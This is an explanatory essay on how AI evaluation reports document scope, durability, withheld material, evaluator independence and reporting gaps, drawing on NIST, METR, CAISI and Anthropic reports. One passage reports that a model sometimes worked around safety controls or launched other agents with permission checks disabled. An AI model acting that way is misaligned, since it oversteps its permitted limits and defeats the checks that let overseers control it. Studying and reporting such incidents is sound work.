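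Developers' safety frameworks call for new assessments both after certain changes and at set intervals. Anthropic's October 2024 policy required a full new assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute (a measure of training effort that also counts improvements in method) or after six months of accumulated fine-tuning and better elicitation. An earlier version had said three months, but Anthropic found that this left its teams too little time for thorough work. In February 2026, it committed to publishing risk reports every three to six months. Google DeepMind's first framework, from May 2024, aimed for tests at every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of fine-tuning progress. OpenAI's April 2025 framework relies more on events, such as the release of a model's weights or major new features.

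Because these numbers differ, they seem to be working judgements rather than measured lifetimes. The EU Code's six-month rule for updating reports on the most capable models is probably a working judgement too. The Code's triggers are more specific and include new tools, more computing power when a model answers, and serious incidents.

Triggers work only if somebody notices the event. Facchini therefore recommends labelling every response with the version of the model that produced it and requiring providers to announce changes. Buyers also need permission to retest. *The Law of Evaluation* (Ho, Martin and Tagal, 2026) describes how a law school negotiated away a licence clause that would have barred it from any "test or review" of an AI product. US federal guidance directs agencies to monitor high-impact AI systems for changes and to avoid contracts that prevent testing. The guidance doesn't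 bind a city office, which would have to ask its supplier for similar terms.

Monitoring means continuing to measure a system once it is in use. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (NIST AI 800-4), reviewed 87 papers and held three workshops on how organisations do this. They sort monitoring into six categories: whether the system still works as intended, whether the service stays consistent, how people interact with it, security, compliance and large-scale impacts. Workshop participants described many practical problems, including that correct answers to live queries are often unavailable, that organisations need thresholds for prompting a review, and that pop-up surveys may attract replies only from unhappy users.

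NIST AI 800-4 documents these problems without prescribing solutions. Its open questions include how often to re-evaluate a system and what should trigger a re-evaluation. Evaluators trying to meet NIST's durability requirement will therefore have few agreed methods to follow.

The office has an advantage over most because its caseworkers still check every reply. Each month, two of them could mark a random sample of 200 routine replies with the original rubric. If the true pass rate is still 88%, they should find about 24 wrong answers. The office could set its trigger at 34 wrong answers, which would cause a false alarm in about 2% of months. If the pass rate fell to 80%, the check would have about an 88% chance of catching it in the first month. But a fall to 85% would set off the trigger only about one month in four.

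A month in which monitoring finds no problems is weak evidence that nothing has changed. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) recommends using monitoring to decide when to reassess a system and warns against treating it as proof that the old result still holds. A monthly sample may also contain too few examples of a rare but serious problem, such as wrong advice about eviction, to show that it has become more common.

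### Can a tester vouch for anything after the day of the test?

Many testing laboratories would be reluctant to forecast how long a result will stay applicable, and ISO/IEC 17025 lets them recommend a recalibration date only if the customer agrees. Facchini is similarly cautious about AI audits, arguing that until researchers understand how providers' changes affect a result, nobody can treat it as evidence for any period beyond the day it was collected.

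This is a good argument against guarantees, but NIST asks only for an account of what would change the results' applicability. An evaluator can write "A new housing rule will invalidate the answers that depend on it" without promising anything about December. Even an outside evaluator who knows nothing about the office's plans could write that sentence.

Calibration practice also uses intervals, but mostly leaves them to the instrument's owner, who knows how serious an error would be. ISO/IEC 17025 requires laboratories to have a calibration programme for their own equipment and to adjust that programme when necessary. Guidance from ILAC, the international association of accreditation bodies, describes several ways to set the interval. In one, the owner lengthens the next interval if the instrument was comfortably within its limits at the last calibration, and shortens it if it wasn't.

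The benefits office is both the tester and the owner, so it has no reason to leave out a retest date. It could repeat its test after six months, then wait nine months if the results are stable and three if they aren't. When an outside company does the testing, it makes sense for the company to list the conditions and the client to choose the date.

### Has anyone tested these forecasts?

Most of the available evidence suggests that evaluators should be modest about how long their results will apply. *OpenTWBench (Open Taiwan Benchmark)* (2026) is an unusually clear example. On 24 August 2026, its developers fixed a set of questions about Taiwan on which the models then available scored between about 47% and 75%. By 14 October, only 29 of the 108 models on the public leaderboard fell within that range, and the best scored 92%. The paper puts the useful life of the range at about six weeks.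 But the questions still separated the best and worst models by more than 90 points, so the benchmark remained useful for ranking models after the range no longer described most of their scores.

*LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) tested a preregistered prediction that updating an LLM essay grader would change how harshly it marks but leave its agreement with human markers about the same. Harshness changed in all five updates tested, but agreement also clearly changed in four of them, so the prediction failed. Agreement moved in one direction between Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5 and in the other between 4.5 and 4.6, which makes it hard to predict the next change from the last.

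Zhang and Yang had more success with a narrower task. They fixed the thresholds for their 200-call check, then applied it to two later pairs of graders, and it gave the right diagnosis for both. This is encouraging, but two pairs are very few, and the check detects a change after a new version exists rather than predicting when a change will come.

None of these studies checks how often the durability statements in published reports came true. Such a study would be fairly simple if evaluators made forecasts that could be proved wrong, such as "We expect the pass rate on these questions in September to be within five points of today's," instead of "Results may change over time." After a few dozen such forecasts had been checked, readers would know how much to trust them.

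### The benefits office's entry

> These results describe version 4.1 of the assistant on 9 March, answering written enquiries in English under the housing rules in force that day. They do not cover telephone calls or other languages. If the mix of routine and complex enquiries changes, readers can calculate a new overall pass rate from the separate rates for each kind, provided those rates have not changed. The office will stop relying on the results on 9 September unless it has repeated the test. If none of the events below happens first, it expects the routine pass rate on the same questions to be within five percentage points of the March figure. The office has no earlier tests on which to base this forecast. It will publish the September result whether or not the forecast is correct. The head of service is responsible for acting if any of the events below happens.

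| Trigger | How the office will notice | What it will do |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier changes the model, instructions, tools or filters | The supplier has agreed to give 30 days' notice, and staff check the version number every week | Stop relying on both pass rates and repeat the whole test |
| The city changes a housing rule | The policy team tells the evaluators before the rule takes effect | Rewrite the affected answers and ask those questions again |
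| Complex enquiries rise or fall by more than ten percentage points as a share of the total | Staff count them each month | Recalculate the overall pass rate and check whether the topics have changed |
| Caseworkers find 34 or more wrong answers in a monthly sample of 200 routine replies | Two caseworkers mark the sample with the original rubric | Look for a cause and repeat the routine part of the test |
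| The grader's version changes | Staff check it before each run | Have the new version mark the 200 answers that caseworkers have already marked |
| The assistant reveals another resident's details | A caseworker or resident reports it | Take the assistant offline and investigate |

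## What may a report withhold, and who should vouch for it?

The benefits office could publish all 400 enquiries with the assistant's answers and the grader's marks, so that anyone could check its work. But the enquiries describe residents' debts, illnesses and family disputes, and removing the names wouldn't always hide who wrote them. The office also plans to repeat the test in September, and the supplier could tune the assistant to the published questions. The supplier may also want to keep the assistant's instructions from its competitors.

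ISED wants evaluators to share as much as they can by default, but it accepts that some material is too risky to publish. A test of whether a model can help with weapons or cyberattacks may contain detailed answers that would help an attacker. A full account of how testers got round a model's safeguards would show others how to do the same. Publishing test questions also risks contamination.

rafalfryc's *Comments for NIST's "Zero Draft" on Testing, Evaluation, Verification, and Validation* (2025) points out that California's privacy law doesn't require businesses to reveal trade secrets in their risk assessments.

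Some of these reasons are temporary. Details of an attack are dangerous until the developer fixes the weakness, and test questions need protection only while evaluators still use the test, but residents' details should stay private permanently. A report should therefore give a reason for each omission and, where possible, the date or event after which the evaluators will publish the material.

### What readers can check without the questions

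When evaluators can't release a dataset, ISED asks them to explain how they created and validated it, and to provide metadata and possibly synthetic examples. For the office, the metadata would include the number of enquiries on each topic, their dates, and the housing rule behind each answer. A reader who learned that only three of the 400 enquiries were about eviction would know not to rely on the test for eviction cases.

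Synthetic examples are made-up questions that resemble the real ones. They can mislead readers if their writers make them clearer than real enquiries. The office could check for this by giving its examples to the assistant. If the grader passed the assistant's answers to 19 of 20 made-up complex enquiries, but only 62 of the 100 real ones, the examples would be too easy.

Much of what readers need isn't sensitive. The STREAM checklist by McCaslin and colleagues includes the number of questions, their format, how evaluators developed the grading criteria and how closely human graders agreed. Even when a test is about biological weapons, evaluators can usually report these details without helping anyone make a weapon. If a report withholds the questions for safety and also leaves out the number of runs, safety is probably not the only reason for the omissions.

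### How much of a test should stay private?

ISED advises holding back some test questions. It does not specify how many, but it leans towards a large share because developers can use released questions to generate similar ones for training.

The right share also depends on what the private questions are for. Suppose the office published a random selection of its 400 questions and kept the rest private. If a later version of the assistant passed about 83% of the private questions, the margins of error would be roughly as follows.

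| Published | Private | Margin of error for the score on private questions | Gap between the two scores needed to rule out chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 360 | 40 | 12 points | 12 points |
| 200 | 200 | 5 points | 7 points |
| 40 | 360 | 4 points | 12 points |

Publishing half the questions and keeping half private is best for detecting whether the assistant has learned the published ones. Keeping 360 private is best for getting a precise score that publication can't have inflated, and the 40 published questions are enough to show readers what the test is like. Keeping only 40 private works poorly for both purposes.

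Even if the questions stay off the web, the supplier has had access to them, because its servers received all 400 during the test. The office would need a written promise that the supplier will delete them and not use them for training. It could also add 100 new enquiries in September. If the assistant did much better on the old questions than on the new ones, the supplier might have broken its promise.

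The case against secrecy is that outsiders can't find the mistakes in a test they can't read. McCaslin and colleagues complain that developers often report results from their own private tests with little documentation. They also note that the drug company Merck obscured worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx for five years before the drug was withdrawn. An error in an answer key is much less serious, but it can also go unnoticed for years if only the people who wrote the key see it.

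Evaluators can partly solve this by promising to publish the questions when they retire the test. With the report, they can publish a hash, a short code calculated from the file of questions. Anyone can later recalculate the code from the released file, and if the evaluators have changed even one question, the codes won't match. Readers who have to make a decision before then need somebody they trust to see the private material.

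### A fuller version for trusted readers

ISED distinguishes three audiences and would give each a different level of detail.

| Audience | What ISED would share | What the office could share |
|---|---|---|
| The public | Enough to understand the results, with little risk of misuse | Pass rates, the rubric, the number of enquiries on each topic, and examples |
| Trusted bodies, such as governments and independent overseers | More sensitive information, under suitable controls | All 400 enquiries without names, with the answers and marks |
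| The developer or system owner | Detailed findings, including weaknesses to fix | The kinds of mistake the assistant made, with examples from outside the test |

Information that helps the supplier can make the next evaluation less useful. The supplier could fix the assistant faster if it knew exactly which answers had failed, but it might then fix only those answers. The office should therefore usually describe the failures by type. But if a question made the assistant reveal a resident's details, the supplier would need the exact wording at once, and the office would have to replace that question.

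When details are too dangerous to publish, McCaslin and colleagues' rule is that the developer gives them to an independent third party, such as a government AI institute, and includes a statement from that party in its report. Developers may do this whenever they reasonably believe that publication would not be in the public interest. The rule suits weapons tests, but a company's wish to stay ahead of its competitors is a different kind of reason for withholding details.

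METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is an example of a report that withheld information partly for commercial reasons. METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to protect confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster.

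METR had kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them. It also published a table showing which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what is missing but can't judge it for themselves. That limit matters because another expert might have read the same documents and disagreed. According to METR, much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

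A trusted reader can still correct the public account. METR saw a private version of Anthropic's risk report before writing its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed with the company that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the public version described the speed-up as "not yet" a factor of two. In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just under two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor". The two versions are consistent, but the public one sounded considerably more certain.

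### The six features of an audit card

Readers who have to take someone's word for part of a report need to know who that person is and what they could see. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a template for this information, based on 25 earlier papers and interviews with ten experts. The template has six features, and evaluators should also justify their choices and state their assumptions and limitations.

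| Feature | What to report | How it could change a reader's view |
|---|---|---|
| Auditor identity | Expertise, track record and background | A team without a housing adviser may miss a plausible but wrong deadline |
| Scope | What the evaluators tested, for what purpose, and when the results will be obsolete | Results for a model alone may not hold for the finished assistant |
| Methodology | The procedure, why it suits the purpose, and how to interpret the scores | A high score means little if the test measured something else |
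| Access and resources | Which parts of the system the evaluators could use, with how much time, money and computing power | Finding no faults in two days is weaker evidence than finding none in two months |
| Process integrity | Who selected the evaluators, and who paid them | A supplier could choose evaluators with a reputation for leniency |
| Review and communication | Who checked the work, and where readers can send corrections | An error is more likely to survive if nobody outside the team looked for it |

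Staufer and colleagues allow evaluators to report their backgrounds anonymously or as a group. This protects individuals but makes conflicts of interest harder to spot. A team could still disclose, without naming anyone, that one of its members used to work for the supplier.

Official guidance has been weakest on access. Of the 21 laws, company policies and other frameworks that Staufer and colleagues examined, eight called for reports to cover process integrity, but only two called for them to cover access and resources. The experts they interviewed said people mostly judge evaluators informally, by reputation and past work. That may be enough for researchers who know one another, but a city official choosing an AI assistant probably hasn't heard of any of the evaluators.

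Filling in the card takes time that a small team might otherwise spend on testing, and Staufer and colleagues concede that readers will find it hard to verify what evaluators disclose.

### What the evaluators could see

A short description of the evaluator's access can prevent a serious misreading. When METR (2026) assessed Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release, its main evidence included scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a member of staff, all of which came from Anthropic. METR ran a few of its own tests over ten business days. Without that description, a reader could easily think that an independent organisation had run all 212 benchmarks.

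Evaluators disagree about how much access they need. In comments to NIST, rafalfryc compares testing only the finished model to crash-testing a car without inspecting its parts, but still recommends access to only the finished model and its training data. The comments exclude the training procedure and architecture because these are valuable secrets that often reveal little about how the model will behave.

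The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter about evaluators who work inside AI companies, calls for much more. Its signatories want these evaluators to have the same access as a company's highly privileged employees, except to sensitive data belonging to customers and other third parties.

The right level of access depends on the claim. The office can find out whether the assistant gives correct deadlines by asking it questions, as a resident would. Such questions wouldn't show whether a company follows its own safety procedures during training. A report should therefore state what access the evaluators had for each claim and list anything they asked for and didn't get.

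### Who paid, who had worked there, and who could edit?

METR opens its summary for Mythos 5.1 with a note on independence, stating that Anthropic didn't pay for the work. METR wrote the first draft, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the final text. The lack of payment removes one reason for METR to please Anthropic, but readers can't tell whether Anthropic's edits corrected a date or softened a conclusion.

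The Forum's signatories want evaluators to keep full editorial control. They would allow companies to redact reports only through a time-limited process, and only to protect critical interests in intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security and public safety. Anthropic's right to redact any non-public information in METR's October assessment was broader. Letting a company point out factual errors before publication is useful, because evaluators make them. The evaluators can then publish a list of the changes the company requested and how they responded to each one.

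*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) warns that a developer with too much control over evaluators' unpublished notes could undermine the independence of their work. It also suggests rotating evaluators, since people who return to the same company year after year may grow too comfortable there.

The Forum has a more detailed standard, AEF-1, which sets minimum conditions for independent evaluations. Transluce's *Governance* page dates it to 4 December 2025. Transluce, itself an evaluator, founded the Forum and chairs it. Under AEF-1, the company whose system is being tested must not control the evaluator organisationally or financially, and the evaluator must clearly disclose potential conflicts of interest. One question on its checklist is whether any evaluation staff "simultaneously work for" the company or its direct competitors.

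Bak-Coleman (2026) points out in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that the word "simultaneously" excludes past and prospective ties. An evaluator who left the company last month, or is negotiating for a job there, could truthfully answer no. One person who worked on METR's October assessment was in talks with Anthropic about a job. By comparison, the journal *PNAS* counts interests from the 48 months before submission.

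Bak-Coleman also objects that AEF-1 requires evaluators to disclose a competitor's stake in them but doesn't expressly forbid a competitor from controlling them. In November 2026, OpenAI announced that the interpretability company Goodfire would be an embedded assessor. Anthropic had invested in Goodfire in 2025. The announcements don't show that Anthropic has any control over Goodfire, but a reader would want to know about the investment. Two American heart associations have a stricter rule for the panels that write their guidelines. Members with ties to a competing product may join the discussion but can't vote on the affected recommendations.

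Some of these gaps are smaller than they look. AEF-1's checklist has no question about job offers, but its general duty to disclose potential conflicts could cover one, and Bak-Coleman's source for the job talks is METR's own disclosures. Still, people filling in a checklist tend to answer only the questions on it, so adding "in the past four years, or in current negotiations" would be an easy improvement.

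Evaluators' financial dependence on AI companies is harder to fix with a checklist. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)* (2026) objects that safety claims about AI still rest entirely on companies' own tests or outside assessors the companies select. The auditors that companies promised to hire under the White House Accord could raise the same problem. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that the leading companies pay into a common fund, so that no evaluator depends on a fee from the company it is assessing. The industry would still be paying, so it would matter a great deal who decides how to spend the money.

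Charitable funding doesn't guarantee independence either. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026), Bak-Coleman argues that many of the Forum's twelve members have close ties to the AI industry through their donors and staff. An unpaid evaluator may also worry about losing access if a report is too critical. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) therefore examines who controls evaluators' computing power, data, funding and access to models. It recommends written access terms that last for several years. It applied this test to Kenya's part in a joint exercise on AI agents and found no public record of how long Kenya's access would last or whether Kenya could renew it.

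### What can an outside statement establish?

An outside reviewer can check whether the withheld material exists, whether the public description of it is fair, and whether the conclusions depend on it. To be useful, the review has to address particular claims. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or falsify developers' specific safety claims and report the results publicly. Readers learn very little from "we found the evaluation rigorous" and much more from "we re-marked 50 answers and disagreed with three of the marks", which describes what the reviewer did.

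Even a careful reviewer usually checks only a sample. Suppose the office's caseworkers made ten mistakes in the 200 answers they marked by hand. A reviewer who re-marked 50 of these at random would have about a 95% chance of picking at least one mistake. If there were only two mistakes, the chance would fall to 44%. These figures assume the reviewer chose the sample. If the office chose it, staff could have picked the 50 answers they were surest about.

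A reviewer can't vouch for documents they haven't seen. Volkswagen manipulated the emissions tests of its diesel cars, and an outside expert who read only the test results could have honestly confirmed that the company had reported those results correctly. A reviewer's statement should therefore list what they saw, who selected it and what they didn't check.

### The benefits office's entry

> The office paid for this evaluation. The supplier provided the test account for free. The evaluators report to the head of service, who will also decide whether caseworkers can stop checking replies. One evaluator worked for the supplier until 18 months ago and did not mark any answers. The supplier read a draft and requested six changes. The office corrected two factual errors and refused the other four requests, which it has published with its reasons. The housing team of a neighbouring city, which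 has no contract with the supplier, reviewed the evaluation without payment. The team read all 400 enquiries with the names removed. It then randomly chose 50 of the 200 answers that caseworkers had marked, and marked them without seeing the earlier marks. It agreed with the caseworkers on 47. It did not see the supplier's instructions or check the statistical calculations. The team wrote its own statement, which the office has published in full.

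| Withheld | Reason | What readers get instead | When the office will publish it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 400 enquiries and the assistant's answers | They contain personal information, and the office will use the questions again | Results by topic, a hash of the file, and the 40 practice enquiries with personal details changed | Never in full. It will publish versions without personal details when it retires the test |
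| The assistant's instructions | The supplier considers them a trade secret | The version number and a list of the assistant's tools | Only if the supplier agrees |
| Names of the caseworkers who marked answers | Privacy | Their roles and years of experience | Never |

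## What do published evaluation reports document, and what do they leave out?

Most published AI scores come with much less explanation than the benefits office has now given for its 83%. A June 2026 survey of more than 100,000 results, published by the *Evaluation Cards* reporting-format project, found that 96.5% of scores lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test.

### A survey of 100,000 results

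To work out what a report should contain, the researchers reviewed 52 papers on evaluation practice, extracted 730 recommendations, and interviewed 10 evaluators, engineers and policy specialists. They then built a tool that collects published results from leaderboards, evaluation software and volunteers, and checks which details accompany each score. It covers 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and 101,843 results. These counts come from the abstract, but the main text gives 12 interviews and 101,955 results.

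| What the tool checks | Finding |
|---|---|
| Reproducibility: does the score come with the basic settings for a rerun? | 96.5% of scores lack at least one |
| Completeness: how much of a 28-field form can the tool fill in for each benchmark? | A median of 10.7%, or three fields |
| Provenance: who reported the result? | For 98.2% of pairings of a model with a benchmark, only one party did |
| Comparability: do different organisations report similar scores? | In 94 of 181 groups of results (51.9%), scores differ by more than 5% |

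For most benchmarks, the reproducibility check requires only the temperature, which was missing for 93.9% of scores, and the maximum answer length, which was missing for 95.6%. A report can pass this check without giving enough information to repeat the evaluation. The benefits office would pass because it gives both settings (0.3 and 800 tokens), but nobody else can rerun its test without the 400 enquiries.

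The tool can also miss details that were published. If a developer prints the temperature in an appendix and a leaderboard copies only the score, the tool will probably count the temperature as missing. This affects the survey's most striking comparison, which covers 180 pairings that both the developer and an outsider had reported. The outsiders' records contained 16.6% of the basic settings, and the developers' records contained none. This is good evidence that developers' scores circulate without their settings, but weaker evidence that developers never wrote the settings down.

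The completeness figure needs even more caution. The tool takes its descriptions of each benchmark's goals and limitations from another database, which had matching records for only 211 of the 635 benchmarks. The median benchmark therefore probably has no record, and the 10.7% partly reflects how much information the researchers had collected. Similarly, no benchmark had an entry for whether its creators still maintain it, but the tool shows this only if somebody volunteers the information.

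Results that only the developer had reported made up 15.1% for agent benchmarks, 12.5% for general ones and 0.8% for safety ones. Most of the other single reports came from outsiders whose tests nobody else had repeated, so the 98.2% does not mean that developers usually evaluate their own models.

The 51.9% comes from a small part of the data, the 181 groups in which several organisations had reported on the same metric. Among all pairings with more than one reporting party, the tool flagged only 7.2%. The tool also ignores chance variation. On a 30-question test, two extra correct answers raise a score by almost seven points, which is enough to count as a disagreement.

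Some disagreements probably come from how tests are labelled. The researchers traced a score of 99.4% for GPT-5 on "MATH" to the advanced part of MATH-500, a smaller set of problems. A reader who compared that score with another model's score on the full MATH benchmark would be comparing results from two different tests.

### Surveys of whole reports

Staufer and colleagues, who designed the audit card, read 20 reports on leading AI systems from October 2023 to February 2025. They wanted to know whether each report covered who did the work and what the report's limitations were, which a database of scores can't show. They scored each report 0, 1 or 2 on how thoroughly it covered each of nine items, and checked which of 21 laws, policies and other frameworks call for the same items.

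| Item | Average score for the 20 reports (0–2) | Frameworks that ask for it (of 21) |
|---|---|---|
| Limitations | 1.30 | 10 |
| What the evaluators tested | 1.25 | 15 |
| How they tested it | 1.15 | 13 |
| Reasons for their choices | 1.10 | 11 |
| Review and communication | 1.10 | 16 |
| Who the evaluators were | 0.75 | 11 |
| Assumptions | 0.56 | 7 |
| Access and resources | 0.35 | 2 |
| How the evaluators were chosen and paid | 0.15 | 8 |

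The overall average was 0.86. Only three reports gave any information about selection, conflicts of interest or contracts, and these mostly described the people hired to provide human scores for comparison. None of the 20 reports gave criteria for deciding when its results would be obsolete, and most of the guidance did not cover durability either.

Reports from outside evaluators scored only slightly higher than developers' own. The seven from METR, Apollo Research and government institutes averaged about 0.98, and the 13 from developers averaged about 0.80. Scores also varied within companies. Four Google DeepMind documents ranged from 0.56 to 1.44, so a company's reputation did not reliably predict what its next report would contain.

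These scores measure disclosure, not quality. A report that disclosed it had received no outside review, and explained why, could earn full marks for that item. The three-point scale is also too coarse to distinguish a good account of limitations from an excellent one.

The survey is now dated. Its newest report is almost two years old, and its frameworks include a US executive order that has since been repealed and a draft of the EU Code that the final version has replaced. *BetterBench* (2024), an even older study by Anka Reuel and others, found that 17 of 24 benchmarks lacked easy-to-use scripts for replicating their results. That figure describes what benchmark creators supplied at the time, so it doesn't measure the quality of today's evaluation reports.

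### Two recent reports: objectives and consultation

A close reading of two reports can catch problems that a checklist would miss. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) at NIST, is a 21-page report on a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download. Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published on 1 September 2026, is more than 200 pages long. Neither organisation claims to follow NIST's outline, so the outline's four requirements serve here as questions for a reader to ask.

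On page 4, CAISI says it wanted to "assess the capabilities, security, and safeguards of GLM-5.2" and compare the model with earlier leading models from the United States and China. These aims are clear, but CAISI doesn't name a decision that the results should inform. A company thinking of running the model on its own servers and an official tracking China's progress would need different evidence. CAISI also doesn't mention consulting anyone about what to test.

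Anthropic better explains the purpose of its evaluations. It tests models against risk thresholds in its own safety policy and uses the results to make a decision about safeguards (p. 2). It writes that outside evaluators' input "contributes to our risk determinations" and to decisions about release (p. 13), but it explains how it seeks experts' input only in a separate compliance document.

### Definitions

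CAISI describes every benchmark and the number reported for it (pp. 16–18). ExploitBench, for example, gives a model 41 known weaknesses in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The model earns up to 16 "flags" for steps towards a working attack, and the score is the share of available flags it captures. This description lets a reader see that GLM-5.2's 21.4% is a share of flags, not the share of attempts in which it broke into the browser. CAISI also warns that its biology test measures "compliance and detail, not accuracy" (p. 18), so a model could score high by giving long, wrong answers.

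The definition for the software test SWE-bench Verified is less reliable. In the GLM-5.2 report, the score is the percentage of "relevant test cases" that a model's code passed (p. 16). When CAISI evaluated another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, in April 2026, it defined the score as the percentage of tasks solved. Yet DeepSeek's score is nearly the same in both reports, at 73.6% and 74%. If solving a task means passing all its test cases, a model that passed nine out of ten test cases on every task would score 90% by the first definition and zero by the second. One of the definitions is probably loosely worded, but a reader can't tell which.

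CAISI also leaves out some smaller details. SWE-bench Verified originally had 500 problems, and CAISI doesn't explain why its version has 489. It gives the number of requests in its cyber safeguards test (30) but not in its biology one. It used AI models to grade answers in several tests without naming the models or reporting how often people agreed with their grades. Publishing these details wouldn't help anyone misuse the model.

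Anthropic defines its chemical and biological thresholds in plain language. A model reaches the lower threshold, CB-1, if it could "meaningfully help" somebody with a basic technical background make a known weapon (p. 2). "Meaningfully" is hard to interpret, so readers need the later pages on what Anthropic measured to see how it applied the word.

The description of the system under test is less consistent. Mythos 5.1 is described as having "more permissive safeguards" on page 2 but "no safeguards" on page 12, which also mentions a separate "helpful-only" version without safeguards. The difference matters in a test of dangerous abilities because safeguards can cause refusals that look like inability.

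Anthropic also reports that Mythos 5.1 sometimes worked around safety controls or started other agents with permission checks disabled, in "fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions" (p. 4). The executive summary doesn't say how many completions Anthropic monitored. If it monitored ten million, there could have been nearly a thousand cases.

### Procedures

CAISI includes a lot of procedural detail in a short report. It ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers, using the compressed version that Z.ai seems to offer customers, and warns that Z.ai's online service might give different results (p. 19). It names the agent software and gives the token budgets (pp. 19–20). It reproduced Z.ai's published scores on two tests to check for configuration errors. It also explains which models had their safeguards turned off for which tests.

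CAISI used a prompt supplied by Z.ai for the mathematics tests and discloses that scores were 5–10% lower without it (p. 17). CAISI doesn't say whether the other models received this prompt or one that suited them better. All five models in the main table scored between 95% and 100% on these tests, so a difference of that size could easily change their ranking.

The report also omits how many times each model attempted each question, but readers can partly infer this from the scores. On a test of 30 mathematics problems, GLM-5.2 scored 98.6 ± 0.8 (p. 15). A single attempt at each problem couldn't have produced 98.6%, because 29 correct answers would be 96.7% and 30 would be 100%. The figures fit 207 correct answers out of 210, or seven attempts at each problem, if all 210 answers are treated as independent.

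If that is what CAISI did, the margin is too narrow for a reader who wants to know how GLM-5.2 would do on new problems. For example, if all three wrong answers came from the same problem, the standard error for similar problems would be about 1.4 points instead of 0.8. The table also doesn't show whether "±" means a standard error or a 95% interval. The numbers match standard errors, so a reader who took them for 95% intervals would think the scores were about twice as precise as they are.

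In its DeepSeek evaluation, CAISI said it had committed to its benchmarks in advance and "did not select benchmarks on the basis of results". The GLM-5.2 report contains no such statement. Both evaluations list nine capability benchmarks, but the later one adds ExploitBench and drops ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning. CAISI may have had a good reason for the change, such as a growing interest in cyber risks, but the report does not give one.

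Anthropic says that its results come from the final versions of the models unless it specifies otherwise, and that it will note whether each test used Fable or Mythos (p. 12). It prints the questions from its interviews with the model about its welfare (p. 206) and the blocklist it used for Humanity's Last Exam (p. 210). The report gives more space than most to reasons for doubting its results, with sections on blind spots in its behavioural tests (p. 106) and on the reliability of its alignment assessment (p. 127).

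Comparisons with competitors' models are less reliable. The figures for those models are "generally drawn from those developers' published results or public leaderboards" (p. 12), although Anthropic ran some of the tests itself. A small lead over a competitor may therefore come from different scaffolds or settings. Anthropic discloses this, but a reader who goes straight to a chart on page 170 could miss the warning.

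### Durability

CAISI gives no expiry date for its results and names no event that should prompt a new test. But it ties its main conclusion to a date, saying that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable model with downloadable weights "when it was released", so a stronger model released later would not make the conclusion false. CAISI also explains that its misuse results are a lower bound, because people can remove a downloaded model's tendency to refuse (p. 11). Readers therefore know that the results are more likely to be too low than too high.

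The report's cover is dated 8 July 2026, but page 4 gives Z.ai's market value "as of July 17, 2026", the day NIST released the report. Somebody evidently edited the text after the cover date, and the report has no list of changes.

Anthropic handles one ambiguous test result particularly well. A version of Mythos 5.1 without the usual safeguards scored within the range linked to a company threshold for harmful manipulation. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test appeared saturated and used simulated people (p. 3). It also raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing recent incidents in cybersecurity evaluations (p. 2). In the introduction, Anthropic doesn't specify what future events would lead it to revise that estimate again.

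OpenAI keeps its GPT-6 Astra card up to date with a dated change log, which is a useful model for other reports. It published the card on 3 September 2026 and had added six entries to the log by the end of the month. One entry corrects health results after a "misconfiguration in the previous evaluations". Anyone who had cited the old scores could find out that those scores were wrong, though the log doesn't give the old and new figures side by side. OpenAI also warns against comparing the card's safety scores with those in earlier cards, because its policies, graders and datasets change.

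Outside evaluators can also date their findings. On 9 November, METR (2026) published a summary of its tests of Claude Mythos 5.2. METR explains that the observations date from 23 September and concern an early version of the model, and directs readers to a later assessment based on much more internal information. A careful reader would therefore not treat the findings as METR's latest view.

### Why do the gaps persist?

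Release schedules partly explain what reports leave out. Evaluators told Staufer and colleagues that careful testing often conflicts with commercial pressure to release models quickly, and that they sometimes omitted details for lack of time. That pressure has hardly eased since. METR had written its observations on Mythos 5.2 only 22 days after Anthropic published the card for Mythos 5.1.

Government evaluators also have to work quickly to keep their results current. On 1 May, CAISI published its DeepSeek findings and promised a fuller account of its methods and of PortBench, its private programming test. Two months later, the GLM-5.2 report still described PortBench in only two sentences.

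But lack of time can't explain why so many scores are reported without the temperature setting. Somebody had to choose that setting or accept the default, and copying it into a report takes seconds. Developers also have a commercial reason to present favourable results. On the tests DeepSeek chose, V4 Pro appeared about as capable as American models released two months earlier, but on CAISI's tests, which included private ones, it appeared similar to a model released eight months earlier.

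DeepSeek may have reported the tests that its customers recognise, so this doesn't prove that it chose them to flatter the model. A US agency comparing American and Chinese models also has interests of its own. Even so, explaining how DeepSeek chose its benchmarks would help readers decide how much weight to give each result. Commercial incentives can't fully explain the gaps in reporting, since outsiders' records in the *Evaluation Cards* survey contained only a sixth of the basic settings.

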